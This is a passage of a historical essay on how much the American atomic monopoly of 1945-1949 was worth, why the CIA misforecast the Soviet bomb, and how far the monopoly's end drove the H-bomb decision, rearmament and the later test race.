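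Two facts count against the purely military explanation. First, most opponents of preventive war did not know how few bombs the country had in the 1940s, because the number was secret, so they must have had other reasons for opposing it. Some of the generals who wanted the war did know. Second, the government rejected preventive war again in January 1955, when the American advantage in numbers was enormous. A study that cast doubt on whether an attack could destroy the Soviet atomic force did not reach the Joint Chiefs until the following month.

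But the moral explanation is hard to test, because there were always practical reasons against war too. Truman and Eisenhower never had a plan that promised a quick victory, spared Western Europe and left someone able to govern Russia afterwards. Eisenhower once said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. If his advisers had been able to offer him a certain victory with few losses, only the moral objection would have remained, and nobody knows whether it would have been enough to stop him.

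## What the monopoly had been worth, and how far its end was a surprise

For most of its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States had few bombs and would have struggled to deliver them. It may therefore have lost less in August 1949 than advocates of preventive war believed, who thought it was letting a great advantage slip away.

### Bombs, crews and aircraft

The official count stayed at least partly secret until the 1990s, when, as Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, recounts, the secretary of energy released it. These figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

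| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Combined yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 kilotons |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 kilotons |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 kilotons |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 megatons |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 megatons |

The US stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, to 170 bombs, so the United States lost its monopoly in the same year that it first had bombs in large numbers. Even then, their combined yield was less than half that of the "Mike" test three years later.

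Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had 13, and it lacked the trained teams to assemble even those.

The size of the stockpile was so secret that in a 1949 speech Senator McMahon could only ask whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Some war planners also had to guess. Battle (2026) writes in *Atomic Cowboys*, a student journal article that draws on the standard histories, that the planners of Broiler, a 1947 war plan, counted on at least 100 bombs. In June 1948 the commission had barely fifty. That figure is a reason to prefer the official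 count to the one in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, which lists 110 bombs for 1948 and 235 for 1949.

Aircraft were as scarce as bombs. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force that would have carried out an atomic attack, had only 22 bombers able to deliver atomic bombs and about half the people it needed. General Curtis LeMay took over in October 1948 and fired its senior officers, but in 1949 only 44 percent of its aircraft were ready for combat.

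Most of the bombers also lacked the range to reach the Soviet Union from the United States and return. Crews would have had to take the bombs apart, fly the pieces to bases in England, Egypt or Okinawa, and reassemble them there. The Cairo-Suez area had one runway long enough for a B-29, and planners were not sure it was adequate for a B-29 carrying an atomic bomb. For some of Broiler's targets, air force leaders quietly accepted that the crews would not return.

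Crews might not have found their targets either, because the photographs and maps in their folders were often out of date. In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, wrote of the navy's "honest and sincere misgivings" about whether unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defenses and hit targets whose locations nobody knew accurately. The navy was competing with the air force for money, so Denfeld had a motive to say this, but Battle thinks he was close to the truth.

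### What seventy cities would have bought

In October 1948 Defense Secretary Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. A committee of six officers, two from each service, led by General Hubert Harmon of the air force, reported on 12 May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the then-current war plan, Trojan, which called for attacks on 70 cities over about 30 days. By Battle's account, the plan would have used 147 bombs, most of that year's stockpile.

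The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most. The attack might kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the target cities.

The committee thought none of this would make the Soviet Union surrender. It expected the bombing to confirm what the government had told most Soviet people about foreign powers and "increase their will to fight". The Soviet army could still advance into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and shortages of fuel and equipment would slow it only later. The judgment about surrender is credible, since roughly 27 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War and the government had fought on.

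In a covering memo they revised in July, the Joint Chiefs accepted the general conclusions of Harmon and colleagues but called the psychological ones "informed opinions on an admittedly abstruse and controversial matter". They also pointed out that the plan would hit vital industries such as oil harder than the overall figure suggested.

However, the committee had assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Chiefs had assigned delivery to a separate study. When a Pentagon evaluation group looked at Trojan's successor, Offtackle, in early 1950, it found that the Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the planned flights. The group expected half the bombers to be lost in daylight raids, or a third at night. If a third of Trojan's bombers had been lost on the way in, about 98 of its 147 bombs would have arrived, and the damage would have been well below the committee's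 estimate.

The Harmon report found that the atomic offensive would begin a war with the Soviet Union on better terms, but that other forces would have to finish it. People sometimes cite the report as proof that the bomb was useless, which goes too far. The committee called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly to the Soviet ability to make war, and said the advantages of using it early "would be transcending". It wanted more bombs and better preparation to deliver them.

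The planners accepted this. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, those who drew up Offtackle assumed that the Soviets would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing. The Americans and British would hold Britain and North Africa, keep bombing, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet records suggest that planners in Moscow expected much the same war.

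### Berlin and the uses of a threat

The atomic monopoly had a poor record as a threat to make rivals give something up, and the evidence on whether it deterred them from new action is hard to interpret.

American officials hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise. An early attempt to use it as leverage came in September 1945, at a meeting of foreign ministers in London. Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told Soviet foreign minister Molotov that if he did not stop stalling, Byrnes would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Byrnes was probably joking. Stalin decided to be more stubborn, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The Soviets also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946.

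Berlin is the usual test case for what the monopoly was worth. In June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals into the western half of the city, and they kept them closed until May 1949. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade or persuade him to end it quickly. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year, delivering more than two million tons of cargo.

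Truman did try to use the bomb as a threat, though quietly. In July 1948 he sent B-29 bombers to Europe, which Holloway considers the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years. The bombers were meant to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary, although they had not been modified to carry them.

An air force account published by the Department of Defense nevertheless claims that "nuclear deterrent power" stood behind the airlift. The best evidence is that the Soviets never shot down the transport planes, although they could have. But shooting them down would have risked war with the United States whether or not it had atomic bombs, and Stalin may have thought the city would run out of food and coal anyway.

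The airlift also weakened the atomic threat that was supposedly protecting its planes. The military needed cargo planes to move disassembled bombs to overseas bases, and the longer the airlift used a large part of the cargo fleet, the less able the United States was to carry out an attack.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, quoted in *Rethinking the Bomb*, concluded that atomic weapons have given states "precious little coercive leverage". Their conclusion covers the whole nuclear age. Berlin suggests that it largely holds for the monopoly years too, even though the Soviet Union could not then retaliate in kind.

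### Did the bomb hold Stalin back?

Defenders of the monopoly's value can reply that Berlin is a poor test of it, because when a threat successfully deters an attack, there is no attack to observe. The Soviet army was far stronger than any force in Western Europe, but it did not attack. Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington said in July 1948 that fear of atomic retaliation was the only thing that could keep the Soviets from attacking.

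Symington was arguing for a bigger air force at the time, but historians with no such motive have made a milder version of the claim. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious as well as more stubborn. It also gave the Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The historian John Lewis Gaddis credited nuclear deterrence with the unusual caution of the great powers after 1945, although he was describing the whole Cold War, and both sides had the bomb for most of it.

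If the monopoly restrained Stalin, he should have become bolder after it ended in August 1949. The Korean War looks like a good example. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion.

The dates make it doubtful that the Soviet bomb led Stalin to approve North Korea's attack on the South. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind only at the end of January 1950. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese communists could now give Korea more attention. The nuclear balance had barely changed, since the Soviets had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November 1949 and for a third at the end of December. Holloway concludes that the Chinese revolution mattered more to the decision than the Soviet bomb,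 which seems right.

Throughout these years, the CIA's analysts thought that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says later research has vindicated them. If Stalin never meant to invade Western Europe, the bomb did not prevent an invasion. But Stalin already faced an American bomb when the analysts made their judgments, so we can't infer from their being right what he would have done without it.

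There is better evidence that the bomb reassured people in the West, but it is not clear that this reassurance required a monopoly. The alliance signed in April 1949 survived the Soviet test in August and later grew. The Europeans seem to have needed an American promise backed by a large atomic force, and they still had both after the test.

The monopoly did save money, which was probably its most concrete benefit. The armed services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 fiscal year, and Truman held them to about half of that. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, the official air force history, explains that strategic bombers were the only way the country could afford to be strong. The monopoly also left the United States with a small army and a war plan that gave up Western Europe at the start.

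### What the forecasters expected

The loss was more of a shock because the government had not foreseen it. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was responsible for predicting when the Soviets would have a bomb, revised its forecast several times.

| Forecast made in | Earliest date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
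| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July and August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The first forecast, a single paragraph that its drafters called "educated guesswork", was the best. Steury writes that the later ones became more precise but less accurate. British intelligence did somewhat better in July 1948 by predicting January 1951. The CIA issued its last pre-test forecast five days before the test. On 20 September, three weeks after the test and a day after the Bush panel met to examine the debris, the same office issued another paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

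Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told McMahon's committee in October that the agency's prediction of the first Soviet bomb was an "error of a few months" and that "I don't think we were taken by surprise". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date by which his memo to Truman the year before had called a bomb "remotely possible". The memo appears in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. Measured from the date the CIA thought most likely, the error was almost four years. Senator Eugene Millikin's description of it as a "very bad mis-estimate" was more accurate.

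The Soviets themselves had expected to be faster. Their government had set a target in 1946 that the project missed by twenty months.

### Why they were wrong

The analysts' biggest error was about the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the rich ore they could find outside the Soviet Union, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. Analysts concluded that a shortage would hold the Soviet project back even if everything else went well. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining poor but usable deposits in the Urals.

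The analysts had good evidence that their ore figures were wrong. Late in 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there had started making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers showed rail cars of the Bitterfeld calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and by one calculation there was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

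In June 1947 the analysts worked out that this much calcium from the factory pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but they rejected the idea because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the CIA, blamed the misjudgment on hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, may not have been used to relying on reports from spies.

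Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but this worked surprisingly well. They assumed that by June 1947 the Soviets might have a small reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans took 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the Soviets took 32 months from there. The analysts' worst case was therefore off by about five months, mostly because they assumed too late a date for the reactor. The uranium shortage and faith in Western export controls then led the office to add another three years.

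By July 1949 the analysts had better information but misread some of it. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, wrote in a cover note that there was now definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had found signs of the pure graphite that other reactors use for the same purpose, though Arneson warned that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed".

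There was also evidence that the Soviets had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant. Arneson thought they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, but the bomb they tested that August used plutonium. By his own reasoning, heavy-water reactors alone could not have produced it so soon, so some of it must have come from the graphite reactor that nobody had found.

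Spying explains part of the error, though less than people often suppose. The CIA's analysts did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the wartime project, even in July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed. But if espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, without it they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two or three years before the CIA's most likely date.

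A low opinion of Soviet industry and science made it easier to accept the late dates predicted for a Soviet bomb. In March 1948 analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. The same attitude occasionally led to a correct conclusion. At the October hearing Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets could have found "the very best way" to make a bomb without help. Hillenkoetter replied, correctly, that Soviet science was very good, but Johnson was also right to suspect help, which had come from spies.

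Finally, the office spent little time on the subject. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was mainly about the Soviet bomb.

### The fact or the date?

American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999) attributes the shock to the timing, since everyone had assumed that the Soviets would build a bomb sooner or later. This account explains the anger in Congress well. It is also consistent with the newspapers' calm and with Truman's public statement that the development "was to be expected".

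People who had expected an early Soviet bomb were also alarmed, so surprise does not fully explain the reaction. Strauss had pushed for a detection system because he feared an atomic Pearl Harbor, so he was hardly relying on the estimate of 1953. Yet he reacted more strongly than any other official, and his argument that an absolute advantage had become a relative one would have been just as true in 1953. The General Advisory Committee, which included scientists who had long predicted a short monopoly, also asked that October for new plants to be built urgently.

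The known record mostly suggests that American officials had no program ready for a Soviet bomb at any date, so a Soviet test in 1953 would probably have caused much the same alarm as the one in 1949. The National Security Council wrote in November 1948 that the Soviets might match Western atomic, biological and chemical weapons by 1955, but it also warned against spending too much. Truman ordered a full review of what a Soviet bomb meant for American strategy only in January 1950, after the Soviet test. The best evidence would be papers from before August 1949 on what to do when the Soviets got the bomb. If they showed a program timed for 1953 that officials then rushed forward, the shock was the early date.

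## Whether losing the monopoly caused the response

Within about a year and a half of the Soviet test, the United States expanded bomb production, gave the hydrogen bomb the highest priority and rearmed. This timing does not establish that losing the monopoly caused all three. The military had planned the production expansion before the test, and Truman kept holding down the defense budget for nine months after he announced the test, until North Korea invaded the South.

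One possible explanation is that people who feel they have lost something take bigger risks to get it back. Another is that officials reasoned sensibly about a rival that was getting stronger. Or the test may mainly have helped the armed services, laboratories and politicians get what they already wanted.

### Loss framing and a worked example

The idea that losses make people take risks comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. In an example from *Prospect theory* on Kris Yotam's wiki, some people would need to gain $2,000 to make up for the pain of losing $1,000.

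In the standard version, a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size is 2.25 times as bad as the gain is good. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit matters a little less than the one before, so losing 40 hurts less than twice as much as losing 20.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monopoly was worth 100 to the United States and its position after the Soviet test was worth 80. The United States can keep the 80 or take a gamble with an even chance of ending up at 100 or 60. The gamble also averages 80, so someone who cares only about the average would have no preference.

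| Reference point | Value of a sure 80 | Value of the gamble | Choice | Chance of 100 needed to accept the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −31.4 | −28.9 | Gamble | 46% |
| 80 | 0 | −8.7 | Sure 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 19.9 | 19.4 | Sure 80 | 52% |

A person who judges from 100 sees the sure 80 as a loss of 20, which has a value of −31.4. The gamble offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing 40. A loss of 40 has a value of −57.8, so the gamble averages −28.9 and looks slightly less bad. A person who judges from 50 sees only gains. The sure 80 is a gain of 30, with a value of 19.9, while the gamble is a gain of either 50 or 10, and these average 19.4. (The example leaves out probability weighting, which is people's tendency to overrate small chances and underrate large ones.)

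The bias from loss framing is small here. Even someone who judges outcomes against 100 would take the gamble only with at least a 46 percent chance of regaining the monopoly, and at 46 percent the gamble is worth about 78 on average. A bias this small could tip a close decision, but it would not lead anyone to make a plainly bad one.

The table also suggests that people's willingness to gamble depends heavily on whether they have accepted the loss. Someone who has got used to 80 wants a 69 percent chance of success before gambling, because the gamble now threatens a new loss. If loss framing drove the American response, officials' appetite for risk should have been strongest soon after September 1949 and faded as they got used to the Soviet bomb.

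### Whether anyone reasoned this way

The best evidence would be a document in which an official chose the riskier course because only that course could restore the monopoly, while admitting that a safer one was just as good on average. Evidence that the same official had turned down the same gamble before the Soviet test would be nearly as useful.

No published document seems to be that explicit. The closest is Strauss's memo of October 1949, which called for regaining the country's absolute advantage, so his reference point was clearly the monopoly. But he did not describe the hydrogen bomb as a gamble, and he thought going without it was more dangerous than building it.

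McMahon's letter to Truman partly fits the pattern, since it presents a choice between a near-certain loss and a chance of escaping it. Hewlett and Duncan quote him as writing that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first, whereas if the Americans got it first there was "a chance of saving ourselves". But people don't need a bias to prefer a chance of survival to near-certain ruin. McMahon's belief that these were the odds is more doubtful.

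McMahon also wanted an almost unlimited number of atomic bombs before the monopoly ended. On 14 July 1949, six weeks before the Soviet test, he wrote to Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson that strategic bombing with atomic weapons was the country's first line of defense, and that the country could never have enough of them. So the loss of the monopoly doesn't explain his views well, though it gave him a better argument for them.

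The military's response fits loss framing better. John Manley, an associate director at Los Alamos, claimed that before 23 September military leaders had seen no need for a hydrogen bomb. If he was right, they changed their minds when the monopoly ended. But they had also just learned that Soviet scientists were years ahead of the forecast, and that alone would have been a good reason to change their minds.

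Truman's reference point is hard to establish. In his announcement (Truman Library, 1949), he said that the government had always taken into account the probability that other nations would develop atomic energy. A president trying to keep the public calm would say this whether or not he believed it. His budgets are better evidence, and they do not suggest that he was desperate to recover a loss.

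Private papers from the first weeks would be the best place to look for reference points. One candidate is an exchange between two air force generals, Anderson and Cabell (1949), in *Implications of Soviet Atomic Explosion*, which began twelve days after Truman's announcement. (This was S. E. Anderson, the air force's director of plans, and not Orvil Anderson.)

Even with better documents, it would be hard to say what loss framing predicts about the hydrogen bomb decision. The theory applies when one option is riskier than the other, but the two sides disagreed about which option that was. The General Advisory Committee thought building the bomb risked a race in weapons of unlimited power, while the Joint Chiefs thought not building it would leave the country's safety dependent on Soviet restraint. A historian could therefore use loss framing to explain a decision to build or a decision not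 to.

Preventive war is a clearer test of loss framing, since it was plainly the riskiest option. But RAND found no increase in calls for it after the Soviet test, and Truman and Eisenhower both rejected it. Rearmament was more like insurance, a large, certain cost to make a disaster less likely. Loss framing may have influenced some individuals, especially Strauss, but it is a weak explanation for what the government did.

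### Shifting power without any bias

A government calculating coolly would have done many of the same things. If a rival is catching up, it makes sense to invest in new weapons while the lead still provides some protection. A weapon that seemed unnecessary when nobody else could build it becomes more valuable when a rival might build it first. Even preventive war can follow from calculation, if someone thinks a later war is likely enough.

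Calculation and loss framing differ mainly in the choices and timing they should produce. Someone who wants the monopoly back will favor whatever might restore it, while someone who calculates will favor whatever buys the most security for the money, which might be fission bombs, air defenses or infantry. Someone who calculates could also have seen the decline coming since 1945 and started preparing, although even a careful planner would have hurried after learning that the Soviet bomb had arrived almost four years before the CIA's most likely date.

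That calculation explains NSC-68 better than it explains the other responses. NSC-68 based its deadline on a forecast of the Soviet stockpile, and it did not promise to restore the monopoly. In his 1993 lecture, reprinted alongside the National Security Council papers, Nitze recalled that the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China together suggested "a shift in the correlation of forces", a phrase he borrowed from Soviet analysts. The drafters were reasoning about relative power, even if they exaggerated some of the numbers.

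The hydrogen bomb decision involved much less calculation. Paul Fine, a physicist on the commission's staff, wrote a long study of the bomb's costs and effects in December 1949. He estimated that even the tritium for tests by 1952 might require new reactors costing $150 million. He also found that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would destroy little more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. The Pentagon produced no comparable study, and Hewlett and Duncan describe its first working paper as doing little more than repeating the conclusions the Chiefs had reached a month earlier.

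The government was also slow to study what the Soviet bomb meant. Lobner lists a CIA estimate, dated 6 April 1950, of the bomb's effects on American security and on the chances of Soviet military action. Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb nine weeks earlier.

Truman did not necessarily need such studies. Anyone who ranked the outcomes as the advocates did would build the weapon regardless of what the Soviets did, so a rough judgment was enough. Still, any calculations officials made were rough, and Truman decided without a serious military estimate of what the weapon would be good for.

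### The production expansion of 1949

The first American response was already under way when the Soviets tested their bomb. In April 1949 Truman had approved a joint recommendation on production from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, knowing that the Joint Chiefs were working on higher targets. By July he had heard that they would soon ask for a "very substantial" increase, to reach new goals by 1 January 1956. In a letter published as *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, he put the cost of new plants at $300 million or more and extra operating costs at about $60 million a year.

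Truman was skeptical in the letter. He asked whether the existing program was already adequate, whether such a visible acceleration would harm foreign relations, and whether cuts elsewhere in defense could pay for it. He gave these questions to Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, the same three men who later considered the hydrogen bomb.

Their staffs had a draft report by 14 September, when the few people who knew about the radioactive samples were becoming convinced that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The Pentagon had written most of it. Neither the State Department nor the commission had seen any evidence for the report's central conclusion, that more bombs would make the country safer. After the announcement, Lilienthal told Congress that the new construction would cost about $30 million at the Hanford plutonium works and up to $350 million at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The total was not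 far above the July figure, so the test does not seem to have made the plan much bigger.

Truman approved the expansion on 19 October. The next day he said that the Soviet bomb had not influenced his decision, according to *U.S. Move To Expand Atomic Energy Facilities* (1949), in the New Zealand newspaper the Chronicle (Levin). He was right that the plan did not originate with the Soviet test, but he probably understated how much the test mattered. In July he had asked whether the expansion was necessary, and by October he seems to have stopped asking. He also had a reason to play down the connection. He had just refused to ask Congress for extra money that session, partly because a last-minute request would make the administration look more alarmed than it wanted to. Work began with $30 million from existing funds.

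Organizational politics therefore explains this response best. The military had sought more bombs for its own reasons and had already set a date by which it wanted them. The Soviet test probably made the plan easier to approve and may have led to earlier approval.

### The hydrogen bomb order

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet test, a delay that does not look like panic on his part. The bomb's advocates moved much faster, and Strauss drafted his memo within a week of the test's announcement. The delay is better evidence of the opposition to the bomb, and of how slowly the Pentagon answered questions, than of how anyone felt.

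The Soviet test clearly set off the campaign. Theorists at Los Alamos had been working on thermonuclear reactions for years, and the laboratory planned an experiment for 1951, but nobody in the government was pressing for an urgent program. After 23 September, people began looking for a response. That day Gordon Dean talked to McMahon by telephone, then dictated a memo on the need for some tangible answer to the Soviets. Oppenheimer wrote a month later that McMahon's committee had "tried to find something tangible to chew on ever since September 23rd".

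Many already had responses in mind. William Borden, the committee's staff director, had been listing every possible way to increase American atomic strength. In a report that McMahon read out on 29 September, Borden called for a hydrogen bomb in a nuclear-powered airplane and complained that atomic weapons had received no more than a thirtieth of the military budget since the war.

Warner Schilling argued in 1961 that Truman chose the smallest step that kept his options open. His later book with Ken Young, *Super Bomb* (2019), gives the fullest version of the organizational explanation, tracing the conflict over the hydrogen bomb to the distinct interests of the organizations involved. It draws on newly released archives and more than sixty long-unseen interviews.

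This explains much of the quarrel. Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley hoped to run the project to build the tritium reactor. The armed services were fighting over their roles and budgets. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the House Armed Services Committee held more than two weeks of hearings in October 1949 on the place of atomic weapons in American defense. A bigger bomb was likely to help the air force, whose bombers would carry it.

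But Strauss and the Berkeley scientists started the campaign, not the air force. Lawrence had to ask General Kenneth Nichols, the head of the military's atomic weapons organization, for help getting the Joint Chiefs to request the weapon. Membership in an organization was also a poor guide to opinion. The five commissioners split three to two, and scientists who had worked together during the war took opposite sides.

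Domestic politics best explains the date of the order. The Atomic Energy Commission's November memo to Truman included a section on why he needed to decide early. It mentioned that McMahon's committee was preparing to act, that "several scientists have become missionaries for the project", and that without a presidential statement the public would rely on leaks and guesswork. The memo said elsewhere that keeping pace with a determined Soviet effort would require vigorous action, but the section on timing gave domestic reasons.

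By late January McMahon's committee was drafting its own recommendation and planned to finish it on the afternoon of the 31st. That morning Acheson told Lilienthal that the pressure from Congress was too great to delay the decision. Johnson agreed and said they had to protect the president. The three went to the White House, and Truman announced his decision before the committee could meet.

Accounts differ on what Truman said there. According to Acheson's assistant, he said the Soviets' ability to build the bomb left him no choice. Hewlett and Duncan report that he told Lilienthal a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson had not mentioned the weapon on television, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. He may well have said both. Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb better explains the decision itself, since the Chiefs had already persuaded him,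 while pressure from Congress explains why he stopped waiting.

The Communist victory in China also contributed to the response, but it came so close to the Soviet test that nobody can fully separate their effects. On 26 January Acheson told Lilienthal that the collapse of the Nationalist government, along with the continuing Soviet threat, made it hard to resist demands for bigger weapons.

### The defense budget and Korea

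Military budgets did not rise soon after September 1949, as they should have if losing the monopoly had caused rearmament. Truman had set tight limits before the Soviet test. In 1948 Defense Secretary Forrestal asked for about $18 billion for fiscal 1950 and got $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*. In January 1950, when the public already knew about the Soviet bomb, Truman asked for slightly less than that for fiscal 1951.

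| Date | Military budget |
|---|---|
| January 1950 | Truman requests $13.1 billion for fiscal 1951 |
| March 1950 | Johnson sets a tentative limit of $12.2 billion for the three services in fiscal 1952 |
| June 1950 | A Senate subcommittee recommends almost $15.6 billion for fiscal 1951 |
| December 1950 | Truman has endorsed $48.2 billion for fiscal 1951 |
| April 1951 | The request for fiscal 1952 passes $60 billion |

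The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *JCS and National Policy*, shows that Truman's position had changed little by spring. On 4 May, about a month after he received NSC-68, he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word". Three weeks later he said that the budget ceiling was in place. Ojserkis writes in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* that Truman also asked in May whether the Pentagon could cut another $500 million.

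The policy was beginning to weaken. Eisenhower, then president of Columbia University, said in March that the country had disarmed too far, and suggested adding about $500 million. In April Johnson asked Congress for $350 million more and hinted at larger requests in later years. His reasons included the Soviet test, but also the fall of China, trouble in Southeast Asia and Germany, and an attack on an American naval aircraft over the Baltic. He is said to have told associates privately that his economy program was dead.

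Even so, the plans of June 1950 were modest. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the chief of naval operations, proposed forces costing $15.3 billion for 1954, the year NSC-68 described as most dangerous. NSC-68's drafters had in mind a military budget two or three times as large.

North Korea invaded on 25 June. The figures in the table show that the fiscal 1951 budget grew by two or three billion dollars between the Soviet test and the invasion, and by more than thirty billion in the six months after it. Some of the later increase paid for the fighting in Korea rather than for rearmament. Actual spending rose more slowly than the budgets because weapons take years to deliver. In April 1951 Truman expected to spend $19.4 billion on the military in fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion in fiscal 1952, according to a letter in the Truman Library (1951).

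Ojserkis dates the decision to rearm to the twelve weeks after the invasion of South Korea and gives Truman the main role. He argues that the administration was mostly worried about central Europe, where it believed the Soviets had far stronger conventional forces. The invasion persuaded officials that Moscow was willing to let an ally use force, and they began to fear the same in Germany. This explains why a war in Asia led the United States to send four divisions to Europe.

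Truman gave conflicting answers about whether the country would have rearmed without the Korean War. In 1951, when he was asking Congress for money, he said that it should have rearmed even without the war, and would have to some extent. In January 1953 he told a reporter that the invasion was the greatest error of Stalin's career. Without it, he said, "we'd have done what we did after World War I: completely disarmed". He exaggerated, since he was still spending $13 billion a year on defense before the war, but his budgets support his later answer much better than his earlier one.

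The end of the monopoly still contributed indirectly. While only the United States had atomic bombs, Truman could tolerate a weak army in Europe because he could threaten atomic attack without fearing one in return. Once he had to fear retaliation, Soviet conventional strength became more worrying. NSC-68 made this argument before the Korean War began, but Truman did not fund a response in April or May and accepted the argument only after the invasion.

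## Whether the crash program made the United States safer

The hydrogen bomb program gave the United States a second lead over the Soviet Union. That lead lasted about three years by the most useful definition of a hydrogen bomb, although by another definition the Soviets were briefly ahead.

### The tests and the length of the second lead

| Date | Country | Test | Design | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
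| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | Two stages, liquid deuterium | 10.4 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King | Fission only | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | One stage, in layers | About 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, the first of six Castle tests | Two stages, lithium deuteride | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First two-stage test | Two stages, lithium deuteride | 1.6 megatons |

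Mike was the first test of Teller and Ulam's design, which used a fission bomb as one stage and separate fusion fuel as the other. It could not have been used in a war because the whole device weighed about 80 tons and its liquid deuterium had to stay extremely cold. An American planning paper from before the test, which ICAAD has posted in a collection on testing in the Marshall Islands, gave an expected yield of about five megatons, half what Mike produced. Usable bombs were expected to take about another 18 months.

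The Soviet device of August 1953 was much smaller and worked differently. Its designers surrounded a fission core with layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a solid compound that needs no refrigeration. They used ordinary explosives to squeeze the whole ball, which they called the *sloika*, after a layered pastry. Fusion supplied only 15 to 20 percent of the energy directly, and most of the rest came from the uranium layers. The designers tried and failed to scale the device up to megaton yields.

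The Americans switched to lithium deuteride fuel for Bravo, and this made a two-stage bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry. The Soviets dropped their own two-stage bomb from a plane in November 1955, after reducing its yield from about three megatons for safety.

| What counts as a hydrogen bomb | First American | First Soviet | Who led, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large explosion that gets much of its energy from fusion | November 1952 | August 1953 | United States, nine months |
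| A two-stage device | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, three years |
| A two-stage device with solid fuel | March 1954 | November 1955 | United States, almost 21 months |
| Any fusion device that an aircraft could carry | January 1954 | August 1953 | Soviet Union, about five months |

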